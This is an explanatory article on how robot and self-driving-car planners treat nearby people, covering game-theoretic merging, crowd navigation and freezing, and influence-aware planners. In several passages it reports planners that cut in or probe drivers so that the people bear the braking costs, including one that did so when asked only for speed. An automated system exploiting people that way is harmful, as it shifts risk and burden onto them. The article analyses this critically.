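# Cooperative and self-interested planning by robots and self-driving cars among people

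## The shared setting and what each planner optimises

Robots and self-driving cars that move among people need software, called a planner, that decides many times a second where to steer and how fast to go. The planner searches for a movement that keeps its objective low, usually a sum of penalties for danger, delay and discomfort. This is harder among people than among parked cars, because a driver or pedestrian who sees the machine coming may slow down, speed up or step aside, and the machine's best movement depends on which of these happens.

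Planners differ in whose penalties they include in the sum. A self-interested planner counts only the machine's own safety, speed and comfort, so other people matter only as far as they affect these. A cooperative planner also gives weight to other people's penalties, or assumes that both sides will adjust to avoid a conflict. A planner can have either of these properties without the other.

For a long time the choice of objective mattered little, because most planners predicted where people would go and kept out of their way. This made them so cautious that some robots stopped in crowds. In the 2010s researchers began to build planners that also predict how people will react to the machine, and some of the resulting cars cut in front of drivers and made them brake. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, described this as a move from too conservative to too aggressive.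 They argued that better optimisation exposes whatever incentives the designers wrote into the cost function.

### States, actions and two cost functions

One example is a self-driving car that has to merge from a slip road into a lane where a human driver is approaching. The car can merge in front of the driver, or wait and merge behind. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call on-ramp merging a classic setting for a two-player game. The car has little time before the slip road ends, and it can only estimate whether the driver is willing to yield.

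The formal description starts with a state, x, which holds everything about the scene that bears on what happens next. For Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, that means the position, speed and heading of each vehicle, plus the road and lane boundaries. The actions are steering and acceleration. Write u for the machine's action and v for the human's. A model of how vehicles move then gives the next state:

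x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), v(t))

Both actions appear on the right-hand side, so neither party controls the outcome alone.

Each party also has a cost function, M for the machine and H for the human. Each function adds up costs over the next N steps, and the cost of a step can depend on the state and on both actions:

M = m(0) + m(1) + … + m(N−1)

H = h(0) + h(1) + … + h(N−1)

Some researchers write rewards to maximise and others write costs to minimise, but the two differ only in sign. The designers write M, but the planner needs an estimate of H. Sadigh treats H as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the lane edge or to other cars, and fits the weights to how people drive in a simulator. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from someone's behaviour the objective it seems to serve.

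The number of steps, N, is usually small. At every step the planner works out a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes the new state and starts again. Sun and colleagues plan ten steps of a tenth of a second each. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a horizon of 1.5 seconds. Its controller tries a short list of accelerations, each held constant over the horizon, and scores the results on speed, effort and collision avoidance.

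A second or so gives two drivers little time to settle who goes first, so *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) combines two planners. The detailed planner looks half a second ahead. The coarse planner uses much simpler physics to simulate the interaction over five seconds, and its estimate of how well things will go from each position is added as a final term in the detailed planner's objective. The car can then prefer a position whose advantage appears only several seconds later.

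Replanning also helps when a robot's assumptions about people are wrong. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, reports a study in which 234 people solved route puzzles together with a simulated robot. In one condition, the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and kept to its part. In another, it recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a target. The robot made the same wrong assumption in both conditions, that the person would follow the best joint plan, but the pair finished significantly faster when it recomputed.

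### The merge as a table of costs

There are too many possible trajectories to work through by hand, so this example limits each side of the merge to two actions. The machine can cut in or wait, and the driver can brake or hold speed. Lower costs are better.

| Machine | Human driver | Machine's cost | Human's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | Brakes | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Cuts in | Holds speed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
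| Waits | Brakes | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Waits | Holds speed | 5 | 0 | 5 |

These costs, including the six units for a hard brake, are invented for illustration. The 100s represent a collision. In the third row, both hang back and lose time.

A party's best response is the action with the lowest cost to it, given what the other party does. If the machine cuts in, the driver's best response is to brake, at a cost of 6 instead of 100. If the machine waits, the driver's best response is to hold speed, at a cost of 0 instead of 3. The machine's best response is to cut in if the driver brakes and to wait if the driver holds speed. Neither party has an action that is best whatever the other does, so each has to choose based on what it expects the other to do.

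In some merges, a car's best action is the same whatever the other driver does. In Lin and Tian's example of a payoff table, a car can yield or accelerate, and yielding has the higher payoff in both columns, so the car doesn't need a model of the other driver. They note that such dominant actions are rare in realistic traffic.

Two actions form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither party can do better by changing its own action alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may choose at random. The merge has two equilibria that involve no randomness. In one, the machine cuts in and the driver brakes; in the other, the machine waits and the driver holds speed.

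This is the structure of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other, each prefers that the other swerve, and the worst result comes when neither does. (One detail differs. In the textbook version mutual swerving beats swerving alone, whereas here the machine does slightly worse when both give way, 6 against 5.)

There is a third equilibrium, in which both parties choose at random. If the machine cuts in with probability p, braking costs the driver 6p + 3(1 − p) on average and holding speed costs 100p. These are equal when p = 3/97, or about 3%. The same calculation for the machine gives a 95% chance that the driver brakes. Both parties then hang back in about 92 encounters out of 100 and collide in roughly one in 650. The expected total cost is about 9, which is worse than in either of the other equilibria.

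The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium will happen when there are several. Nash already noted that different equilibria can leave the players with different payoffs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry calls the concept relatively weak because it often fails to single out the outcome that sensible players would reach. Suppose a car's planner cuts in because it predicts that the driver will brake, while the driver holds speed because they expect the car to wait. They crash because each is following a different equilibrium. Dragan gives this problem as one of three objections to modelling a driver as someone who solves the game. The others are that the computation is intractable and that people don't make everyday decisions this way.

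### Who leads and who follows

One solution is to assume that one party moves first. In this leader-follower model, also called a Stackelberg game after the economist who described it for competing firms in 1934, the leader commits to an action and the follower chooses the best response. If g(u) is the driver's best response to the machine's action u, the machine, as leader, picks the u that minimises M(u, g(u)). Sun and colleagues plan this way, as does Sadigh.

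In the merge, if the machine cuts in, the driver brakes and the machine's cost is 1. If the machine waits, the driver holds speed and the machine's cost is 5. So the machine cuts in, which lowers its own cost from 5 to 1 but raises the driver's from 0 to 6 and the total from 5 to 7.

If the driver leads instead, holding speed makes the machine wait and costs the driver nothing, while braking lets the machine in and costs the driver 6. The driver therefore holds speed, and the total cost is 5. Only who commits first has changed; the road and the two cost functions are the same. *Who Plays First?* (2024) studies this dependence in groups of robots and looks for the order of play that is best for the whole group. Among people, no regulator sets the order. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) points out that the roles are not always fixed on the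 road and considers the automated car both as leader and as follower. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) suggests choosing the model to fit the situation, with a Nash equilibrium where the parties negotiate simultaneously and a leader-follower game where one of them clearly commits first.

A merging car may not really be the leader. Fisac and colleagues object that the model turns the human into a pure follower, who takes the car's future path as unchangeable and never tries to influence it. The driver would also have to see or predict that path exactly, which they consider hardly realistic beyond very short horizons. They warn that the assumption can make a car undesirably aggressive, and the table shows how. The machine's entire gain of 4 depends on the driver treating the cut-in as settled. If the driver instead speeds up early to close the gap, both are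 trying to lead, and the result is the outcome in the second row.

### Unsafe and exploitative outcomes

Cutting in is unsafe if the driver holds speed. If the driver brakes, nobody gets hurt, and once the machine has cut in, the driver has no better option. The outcome is still bad, because the machine has saved 4 by imposing a cost of 6 on someone else. Such a plan is exploitative because it relies on the other person to avoid the collision while the machine keeps the benefit.

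Calling the outcome worse because 1 and 6 add up to more assumes that the machine's delay and the driver's hard braking can be measured on one scale. Economists often use a more cautious test, Pareto efficiency, under which an outcome is inefficient only if some alternative would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The third row is inefficient, since both parties would be better off in the fourth, but the cut-in is efficient because the only way to spare the driver is to make the machine wait. Objecting to the exploitative plan therefore requires weighing one party's burden against the other's, or appealing to some baseline, such as how the driver would have fared if the machine had stayed put.

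The distinction has a counterpart in traffic engineering. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, note that even a safely completed merge may disturb the main lane and reduce the road's capacity. Tests of planners can miss this. Both equilibria of the merge have zero collisions, so counting collisions doesn't distinguish them, and measuring the machine's travel time favours the cut-in. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, found that researchers mostly evaluate new controllers on such car-centred measures, often in simulations with no human driver. They propose also measuring the other driver's workload and sense of safety.

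### Three places where cooperation can enter

The most direct place to build in concern for other people is the machine's objective. Game theory doesn't require players to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a payoff stands for everything a player cares about, which can include other people. Similarly, Fisac and colleagues note that solving the game more accurately need not make a car more aggressive, since the designer can add a penalty for behaviour such as forcing others to manoeuvre abruptly. A machine that gave the driver's costs the same weight as its own would wait, even as leader, because the total cost is 5 if it waits and 7 if it goes.

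A planner can also assume that the other party will cooperate. The simplest version in Dragan's work treats the person as a perfect collaborator who shares the robot's objective, so the robot plans for both of them at once. The result depends on which objective they are assumed to share. In one of Dragan's studies, a robot handed objects to people and the shared objective was to minimise the person's physical discomfort, so planning for both helped the person. If the shared objective in the merge is instead to minimise the machine's own cost, the planner cuts in, because the lowest entry in the machine's column is 1, and assumes the driver will help by braking. If the driver holds speed and the next replanning step comes too late, the cost is 100 each.

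Constraints rule out some actions whatever their cost. Suppose a safety filter, a check that can override the planner, blocks any move that would cause a collision if the driver held speed. The machine then has to wait, and the driver gets the outcome that a considerate planner would have chosen, although the machine's objective is as selfish as before. If the filter instead allows moves that are safe as long as the driver brakes when necessary, the machine can cut in, and the driver still bears the cost of 6.

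## Planning around predicted people, and why robots stop

The simplest way to choose between cutting in and waiting is to forecast what the driver will do, then plan as if nothing could change the forecast. This method is called predict-then-plan. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots among people before 2010 used it. That line of research began in the 1990s with RHINO and MINERVA, robots that guided museum visitors in Bonn and Washington.

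### Forecast, avoid, steer

The planner repeats three steps several times a second. First, it forecasts where each person will be over the next few seconds. The simplest forecast, called constant velocity, assumes that the person will keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. The planner then forbids or penalizes entering a region around each forecast position, and makes the region larger where the forecast is less certain. Finally, it searches the remaining space for the path to its goal with the lowest total penalty. The forecast stays the same whichever path the planner considers, so the search can't find a path that works only if somebody steps aside.

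In the merge, a constant-velocity forecast predicts that the driver will hold speed. The machine compares a penalty of 100 for cutting in with one of 5 for waiting, so it waits. With one driver this is a good result, since the total of 5 is the lowest in the table. But the forecast is the same for each driver who follows, so in steady traffic the machine waits at the end of the slip road until a large gap appears, even if many of the drivers would have let it in.

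A probabilistic forecast changes little. Cutting in is better on average only if the chance of braking is above 95%, the same chance as in the random equilibrium. The forecast would have to exceed 95% before the machine moved over, when the driver has no reason to brake.

### The freezing robot problem

Pedestrians are even harder to plan around, because there are more of them and no lanes confine them. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the freezing robot problem. In a crowd, once the surroundings become complex enough, a predict-then-plan system rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

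One cause is that uncertainty grows with every step of the forecast. If a robot knows a person's walking speed to within 0.3 metres per second either way, then five seconds ahead the person could be anywhere along a three-metre stretch. A clear path also becomes less likely as the number of people grows. If each person has an independent 2% chance of blocking a path, it is clear 94% of the time with three people and 67% of the time with twenty. Even the figure for three people is below the 95% that the merging car needed.

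Several research groups tried to prevent freezing by building more accurate models of how individuals walk. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that this can't work in general. Even if the planner knows exactly where each of n people will walk, the robot has to fit its path into the space they leave. Each extra person in the same room takes away some of that space, so the robot's best path gets worse as n rises. Uncertainty only enlarges the regions the robot has to avoid. So if a planner with perfect forecasts freezes at some crowd density, a planner with imperfect ones freezes at that density or a lower one.

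Trautman gives the example of a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. Their forecast paths leave no gap, so the robot has to go around them all, although they would have let it through. In one of his trials, the robot made such a wide detour that it hit a wall. People get through crowds like this because walkers adjust to one another and make room for someone approaching.

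The forecast in this argument is perfect only for a crowd that doesn't react to the robot. A forecast that included people's reactions would have to change with each path the robot considered, but predict-then-plan holds the forecast fixed. The argument also doesn't establish the density at which freezing begins, and Trautman accepts that better individual forecasts help in sparser crowds.

### One distribution over everyone's paths

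Trautman considers two ways to bring people's reactions back into the planning. The first is to predict how people will respond to each path the robot might take, assuming they give way. This is the leader-follower idea from the merge. He rejects it for crowds because it treats the robot as able to control everyone, which he expects would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

His own remedy treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and assigns a probability to every combination of paths:

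p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) × p(f_R | z) × p(f_1 | z) × … × p(f_n | z)

Here f_R is the robot's path over the next few seconds, f_1 to f_n are the people's paths, and z is everything the sensors have recorded so far. Each p(f_i | z) describes where person i would probably walk if nobody were in the way. Trautman models this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and fits it to recordings of people walking. The robot has such a term too, with its destination entered as if it were a measurement at the end of the path. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

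The interaction factor, ψ, lowers the probability of any combination in which two parties come too close. For every pair and every time step, it multiplies in the quantity

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the width of the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.01 for two people in the same spot, 0.40 at half a metre, 0.87 at one metre and 0.99 at one and a half. The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths, moves the robot one step along its own part and starts again with new observations.

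Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the most probable combination is the one with the lowest total penalty for each party's departure from its natural path and for closeness between them. If the costs in the merge stood for these penalties, the joint planner would still wait, like a machine that weighs both parties' costs equally. But if the gap is wider and the driver only has to ease off, the driver's penalty is 1 instead of 6. The total for cutting in then drops from 7 to 2, below the 5 for waiting, and the joint planner cuts in. A planner with a constant-velocity forecast waits in both cases.

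So the method is cooperative in that it assumes both sides will adjust, but its penalty for moving a person off their path depends on how widely their forecast spreads, not on how much the move inconveniences them. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) treats that spread as the extent to which the person will make room. Shifting someone by half a metre adds a penalty of 12.5 if the spread (one standard deviation) is a tenth of a metre, but only 0.5 if the spread is half a metre. The method therefore treats people whose movements are hard to predict as flexible, though they may not be.

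Later models changed other parts of the formula. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* points out that ψ is the same for every pair, however willing the two are to adjust to each other. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) learns the joint model from recordings of pedestrians to predict more natural paths. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) argues that planning for a single fixed response from each person is too assertive when behaviour is uncertain. Its planner computes probabilities for both sides' actions, as in the third equilibrium of the merge. The paper also acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on which game describes a crowd.

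### The cafeteria trials

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the joint model in a Caltech cafeteria. The robot had to travel six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among 5 to 30 people getting lunch. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The team attempted some 800 runs over about three months and completed 488.

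An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was getting out of the other's way. These runs counted as unsafe, so the figures below mostly describe collisions that looked imminent.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts (predict-then-plan) | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint paths, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
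| Joint paths, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report the overall rates in the third column and conclude that the best joint planner was more than three times as safe as the one with individual forecasts. This overstates the advantage, because the joint planners did more of their runs in sparse crowds. To correct for this, the last column weights each planner's rate at each density by how often the individual-forecast planner faced that density. After this correction, the best joint planner is about twice as safe, which is still a large advantage.

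The planner with individual forecasts rarely stood still. It searched for space along the edges of the room and crept beside the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough. A fourth planner drove straight toward the goal and adjusted only its speed. It was safe by design, but above 0.55 people per square metre it froze until the crowd thinned out.

The abstract describes the version of the joint model with several destinations as comparable to human remote control at densities near one person per square metre. Its travel times were close to those of the human operators at most densities, but all five of its runs in the two densest groups were unsafe. No remote-controlled run needed an emergency stop.

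### People who don't make room

People can only make room for a robot they have noticed. The first robot that Trautman and colleagues took into the cafeteria carried a camera at about three feet with a laptop on top, and in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre patrons hardly saw it. The team built it up to roughly the size of a human torso, gave it a tablet for a face and put a sun hat on it, and patrons responded well. The operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, and the team acknowledged that this probably influenced the crowd.

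Some people don't see the robot or don't want to move. Trautman's answer is that as the robot gets closer, the evidence that such a person is walking straight on outweighs the model's assumption that they will give way, so the robot goes around them. This works only if the robot still has enough time and space.

In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much planners depend on other people's help by comparing five planners in simulations built from recordings of real pedestrians. When the simulated pedestrians moved out of the way, no planner collided. When the pedestrians followed their recorded paths and ignored the robot, two planners that had learned from simulated crowds collided in 44% and 71% of episodes. ORCA, a rule under which each party does its share of the avoiding, collided in 26%. A plain predict-then-plan controller collided in 9% but ran out of time in another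 15%. The second test is harsher than a real pavement because real pedestrians usually look where they're going, although Zhu and colleagues note that people may overlook a small robot.

Their own planner, HiCrowd, collided in 12% of those episodes and never ran out of time. It follows a group of people already moving in a useful direction, while a short-range controller uses constant-velocity forecasts to keep the robot's distance from people. *Move Beyond Trajectories* says a planner must account for the robot's influence on people to avoid freezing. HiCrowd's results suggest that this is too strong, at least where there is a stream of people to join. *Frozone* (2020) also tries to reduce freezing without assuming cooperation, by tracking which pedestrians are likely to box the robot in. It is designed for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the paper acknowledges that above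 some density a robot will struggle without people's help.

Real-world tests of newer planners have gone well, but they are small. Zhu and colleagues ran HiCrowd 20 times through a science museum on a holiday, often among about ten people, and saw no collisions or freezing. The ethics approval required a supervisor to hold the robot's handle throughout, so visitors may have made way for the supervisor. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes a robot in a gym, a subway station and a shopping mall. People in the gym often blocked the robot's way, and it turned aside to let them pass. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows a collision-free run through an exhibition hall, but states that this doesn't establish statistical superiority. Neither the museum trials nor the exhibition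 run compared rival planners in the same crowd, so the older cafeteria study is still better evidence on whether a joint model helps.

Another approach is to make sure the person knows what the robot intends. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, gave people a wearable device that vibrated to signal the robot's plan, for example that it would yield. In a test where one person and one robot crossed paths, people found this robot easier to understand, trusted it more and made less effort than they did with a robot that only avoided collisions. The method assumes that people are cooperative and, in this form, that they wear the device, which is more realistic in a warehouse than on a street.

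### Corridors, doorways and personal space

In a hospital or a home, the robot usually meets one or two people at a time, and the difficulty is the narrow space. Planners for such places penalise behaviour that is safe but unpleasant. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes two of these penalties. One applies to positions too close to a person. The other applies to appearing suddenly from behind, so that the robot enters the person's field of view while it is still some distance away.

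The planner in that work is CoHAN (Co-operative Human-Aware Navigation). It builds on the elastic band, which treats a path like a rubber band stretched from start to goal and pushed out of shape by obstacles. A timed elastic band also adjusts when the robot reaches each point, so the planner can account for the robot's speed and turning limits. *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity* (2017) added a band for each person. The planner adjusts all the bands together to minimise one sum of squared penalties, which cover the robot's movement and its interaction with people. The output includes a path for the person, which the robot can't impose, so it serves as a guess at how the two might share the work of avoiding each other.

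In a corridor wide enough for only one, no pair of planned paths gets both parties past each other. *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts* (2021) describes CoHAN, a planner that handles this by switching modes. CoHAN plans for both parties while the person is visible and moving. If the person blocks the way completely, the robot backs out, waits at the side until they have passed, and then continues with a plan for itself alone. Because the rule is that the robot gives way, avoiding a standoff doesn't depend on the person moving aside.

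*Watch out! There may be a Human* (2022) extends CoHAN to people the robot can't see yet. In a corridor with many doors, the robot keeps away from the openings in case somebody comes out, and moves to one side when a visible person needs the space. When the robot and a person both need to pass through a narrow gap, the robot stops and lets the person go first.

Distance is only a rough guide to comfort, because a person closing in quickly from four metres can be more alarming than one walking alongside at two. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, therefore used the time left before contact, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Their robot moves as if people and walls repelled it and its goal attracted it. In trials with real pedestrians, the version that used the time measure was more comfortable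 to walk near than the ordinary version, but slower. People rated both versions below a remote-controlled robot, and their answers suggest this was because the human operators drove more smoothly.

### Whether better forecasts help

If Trautman is right, more accurate forecasts will bring limited gains in dense crowds. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested this with a self-balancing robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. The robot used the same planner throughout, with forecasts that either assumed constant velocity or came from S-GAN, a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians. In one condition, three people walked naturally. In another, one person walked straight ahead and did not try to avoid the robot. In the third, one person suddenly turned back.

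When S-GAN produced 20 possible futures at a time, it was more accurate than constant velocity in every condition. With people walking naturally, its average error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39. But the team found no statistically significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how long it took. There were only 10 to 20 trials for each forecast in each condition, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The team also point out that the network's errors often approached a metre, which is large for a room that size.

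*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which analysed data from 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers of blocks at tables around a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot travelled between the same tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. The robot treated people's movement differently in each of five trials: it made no forecast, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would keep a constant velocity, used a neural network's forecast, or used CoHAN's joint plan.

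Lower forecast error was associated with lower productivity for the people and for the team as a whole, and had no significant relation to how uncomfortable people felt. The robot that ignored people reached more of its goals than any other, and teams got more done with it than with CoHAN or the neural network. These results don't make ignoring people a good policy, because the robot was slow enough for people to avoid it themselves, and they reported more discomfort with it than with the neural network. The test also put CoHAN at some disadvantage, since it ran without its backing-off behaviour and updated its plan 8 times a second, compared with 50 for the simpler forecasts.

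Stratton and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that average error leaves out what matters to the planner. Of two forecasts with the same average error, one that underestimates a person's speed may lead the robot to pass in front of them and block their way. The other is that people cooperated less than the joint models assume. The team scored how much each side's movements helped to avoid a collision, with negative scores for movements that made one more likely. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04, so on average the people there weren't helping.

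The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan robot weighed 25. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, but they can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the sites. In Michigan, people often reached around the robot to place a block, and the robot got stuck near the tables and stayed in their way.

The robot's efficiency also partly disadvantaged the people around it. At both sites, people moved faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they felt more uncomfortable when it moved quickly and directly.

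## Planning that uses people's reactions

A constant-velocity forecast leaves out the self-driving car's own move, so it can't distinguish a driver who would brake for a merging car from one who wouldn't. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built an influence-aware planner, which predicts the reaction to each move it considers and picks the move with the best predicted outcome for the car. A poster by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues shows the difference in a lane change. The car merges behind the other driver if the planner treats that driver as a moving obstacle, but in front if it predicts that the driver will brake.

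### One planning problem inside another

The planner uses the leader-follower model from the merge, with whole sequences of actions in place of single choices. A plan u lists the car's steering and acceleration over the next N steps, and g(u) is the sequence that costs the driver least if the car carries out u. Written with costs, starting from state x:

g(u) = the v that minimises H(x, u, v)

u* = the u that minimises M(x, u, g(u))

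To score even one candidate plan, the computer first has to solve the driver's planning problem.

The team used inverse reinforcement learning on simulator driving to obtain the weights in the driver's cost function, H. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the method in full and uses one set of weights for every driver in this version of the planner.

Like any leader-follower model, this one assumes that the driver correctly anticipates the car's plan and doesn't try to lead. Sadigh argues that the first assumption is reasonable because the plan covers a short time, but accepts that the model would work badly against an adversary.

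Control engineers call a system underactuated when the controls move some of its parts only indirectly. A pole balanced on a moving cart is an example, since the motor drives the cart and the cart's motion tips the pole. Similarly, the planner controls its own car directly and the other car only through its driver's reaction.

### The derivative of a reaction

A plan of ten steps, with a steering and an acceleration command at each, contains twenty numbers. There are far too many combinations to try, so the planner starts with a rough plan and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers the car's cost fastest. To find that direction it needs the derivative of the cost with respect to the plan, which has two parts:

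dM/du = ∂M/∂u + ∂M/∂v × dg/du

The first part is the direct effect of changing the plan, such as the time saved by moving over sooner. The second is the effect through the driver. It equals how much the driver's actions change when the plan changes, multiplied by how much the car's cost function changes with those actions.

The difficult term is dg/du, because there is no formula for g. The computer could estimate it by changing each of the twenty numbers slightly and solving the driver's problem again each time, but it would have to repeat this at every adjustment, which is too slow for a moving car. Sadigh and her co-workers use implicit differentiation instead. At the driver's best response, no small change in the driver's actions can lower the driver's cost, so

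∂H/∂v = 0 at v = g(u)

This must remain true when u changes slightly. Differentiating it with respect to u gives

∂²H/∂v² × dg/du + ∂²H/∂v∂u = 0

dg/du = −(∂²H/∂v²)⁻¹ × ∂²H/∂v∂u

With many commands, these second derivatives are matrices, and the −1 means a matrix inverse. The computer now solves the driver's problem once for each plan and gets the derivative from the formula. The method needs a smooth H and finds a plan that is better than nearby plans, though not necessarily the best. It runs in close to real time.

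A version with one number on each side shows what the derivative does. Let u be how far the car moves into the lane, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and let v be how much the driver brakes, scaled so that v = u restores the original gap. Suppose the driver dislikes braking and dislikes a lost gap three times as much:

H = v² + 3(u − v)²

The second derivatives are 8 and −6, so dg/du is 6/8, or 0.75. If the car moves in by a further 0.1, the driver brakes by a further 0.075. Suppose the car's cost is M = (1 − u)² + 4(u − v)², which penalises delay and a lost gap. A planner that ignores the driver's reaction sets v to 0 and moves in by 0.2. A planner that uses the reaction moves in by 0.8, because it predicts that the driver will restore most of the gap. The driver's cost rises from 0.03 to 0.48.

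### Merging, blocking and backing up

The team gave the car a basic objective of avoiding collisions and keeping its speed up, and compared its behaviour with and without an added term about the human driver. They wrote no rules for signalling or negotiating.

In one scenario, the self-driving car and a human driver were in adjacent motorway lanes, and the added term penalised the square of the driver's speed. The planner moved the car in front of the driver, who then had to brake. In another, the car was ahead of the driver in the same lane, and the added term rewarded the driver's position to the left or right. The planner placed the car across two lanes so that the driver would move to the third. At a crossing, the added term favoured the driver going first, and the planner backed the car up slightly, which made it safe for the driver to proceed.

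In these cases, the designers chose the effect the car should have on the driver, and the optimisation found a way to produce it. They also tried asking the car only to reach its destination quickly. It still merged in front of the driver, because a driver who brakes clears the way. This result is more worrying than the others because nobody had asked for any effect on the driver.

Sadigh tested the three scenarios on ten people in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All ten had at least two years' driving experience.

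| Scenario | Effect of the added term on the human drivers | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent motorway lanes | Lower squared speed | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Same lane, car ahead | Moved further left or right, as intended | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Crossing | More drivers went first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

Real drivers moved in the intended direction but didn't match the model exactly. Because the study compared objectives, it shows that a car can push people into a chosen behaviour in a simulator, but not that this saves time or that people would tolerate it on a road. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the planner is more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle. All of this work involved one human driver at a time.

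### Actions that test a driver

A single set of weights can't represent both a driver who is watching the road and one who is looking at a phone. If the car stays in its own lane, both will probably drive straight on, and it won't learn which kind of driver it has met. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had the planner probe the driver by choosing actions to which the two kinds would react differently.

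The planner keeps a probability b(θ) for each possible type of driver, θ. After the driver does v in response to the car's action u, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(v | x, u, θ)

P(v | x, u, θ) ∝ exp(−H_θ(x, u, v))

The second line says that a driver of type θ usually does what is cheap by that type's cost function and occasionally does something else. The planner measures its remaining uncertainty by entropy:

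S(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ)

With two types and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the planner is certain. The planner then minimises

M − λ × (S(old b) − S(new b))

averaged over the types of driver it might be facing. The weight λ sets how much delay or risk the car accepts in exchange for information. If λ is 0, the car learns only from what it happens to see.

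In the merge example, the machine can lower its expected cost by seeing how the driver reacts before it commits. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the driver is attentive and would brake for the machine, and a 20% chance that the driver is distracted and would hold speed regardless. Cutting in immediately has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8, compared with 5 for waiting, so the machine waits. Suppose it can instead edge towards the lane first, leaving itself room to retreat, and that attentive drivers ease off 90% of the time when they see this, while distracted drivers never do. The driver then eases off in 72% of encounters, and the machine can safely cut in at a cost of 1. In the other 28%, it waits.

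If the nudge itself has no cost, the machine's average cost falls from 5 to 2.12. Its uncertainty falls from 0.72 bits to an average of 0.24. But the driver's average cost rises from 0 to 4.32, because the nudge reveals which drivers will brake and the machine then makes them brake. Their combined average cost rises from 5 to 6.44.

### Active and passive estimation

Sadigh and colleagues compared active probing with passive observation in three driving scenarios. The active car nudged into the next lane, braked in front of another driver, or inched into a crossing. To model distracted drivers, the team manually lowered the collision-avoidance weights in a model fitted to ordinary driving.

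With simulated drivers who followed these models, the active car's estimate was more accurate than the passive car's in every scenario. The passive car sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive, or the reverse.

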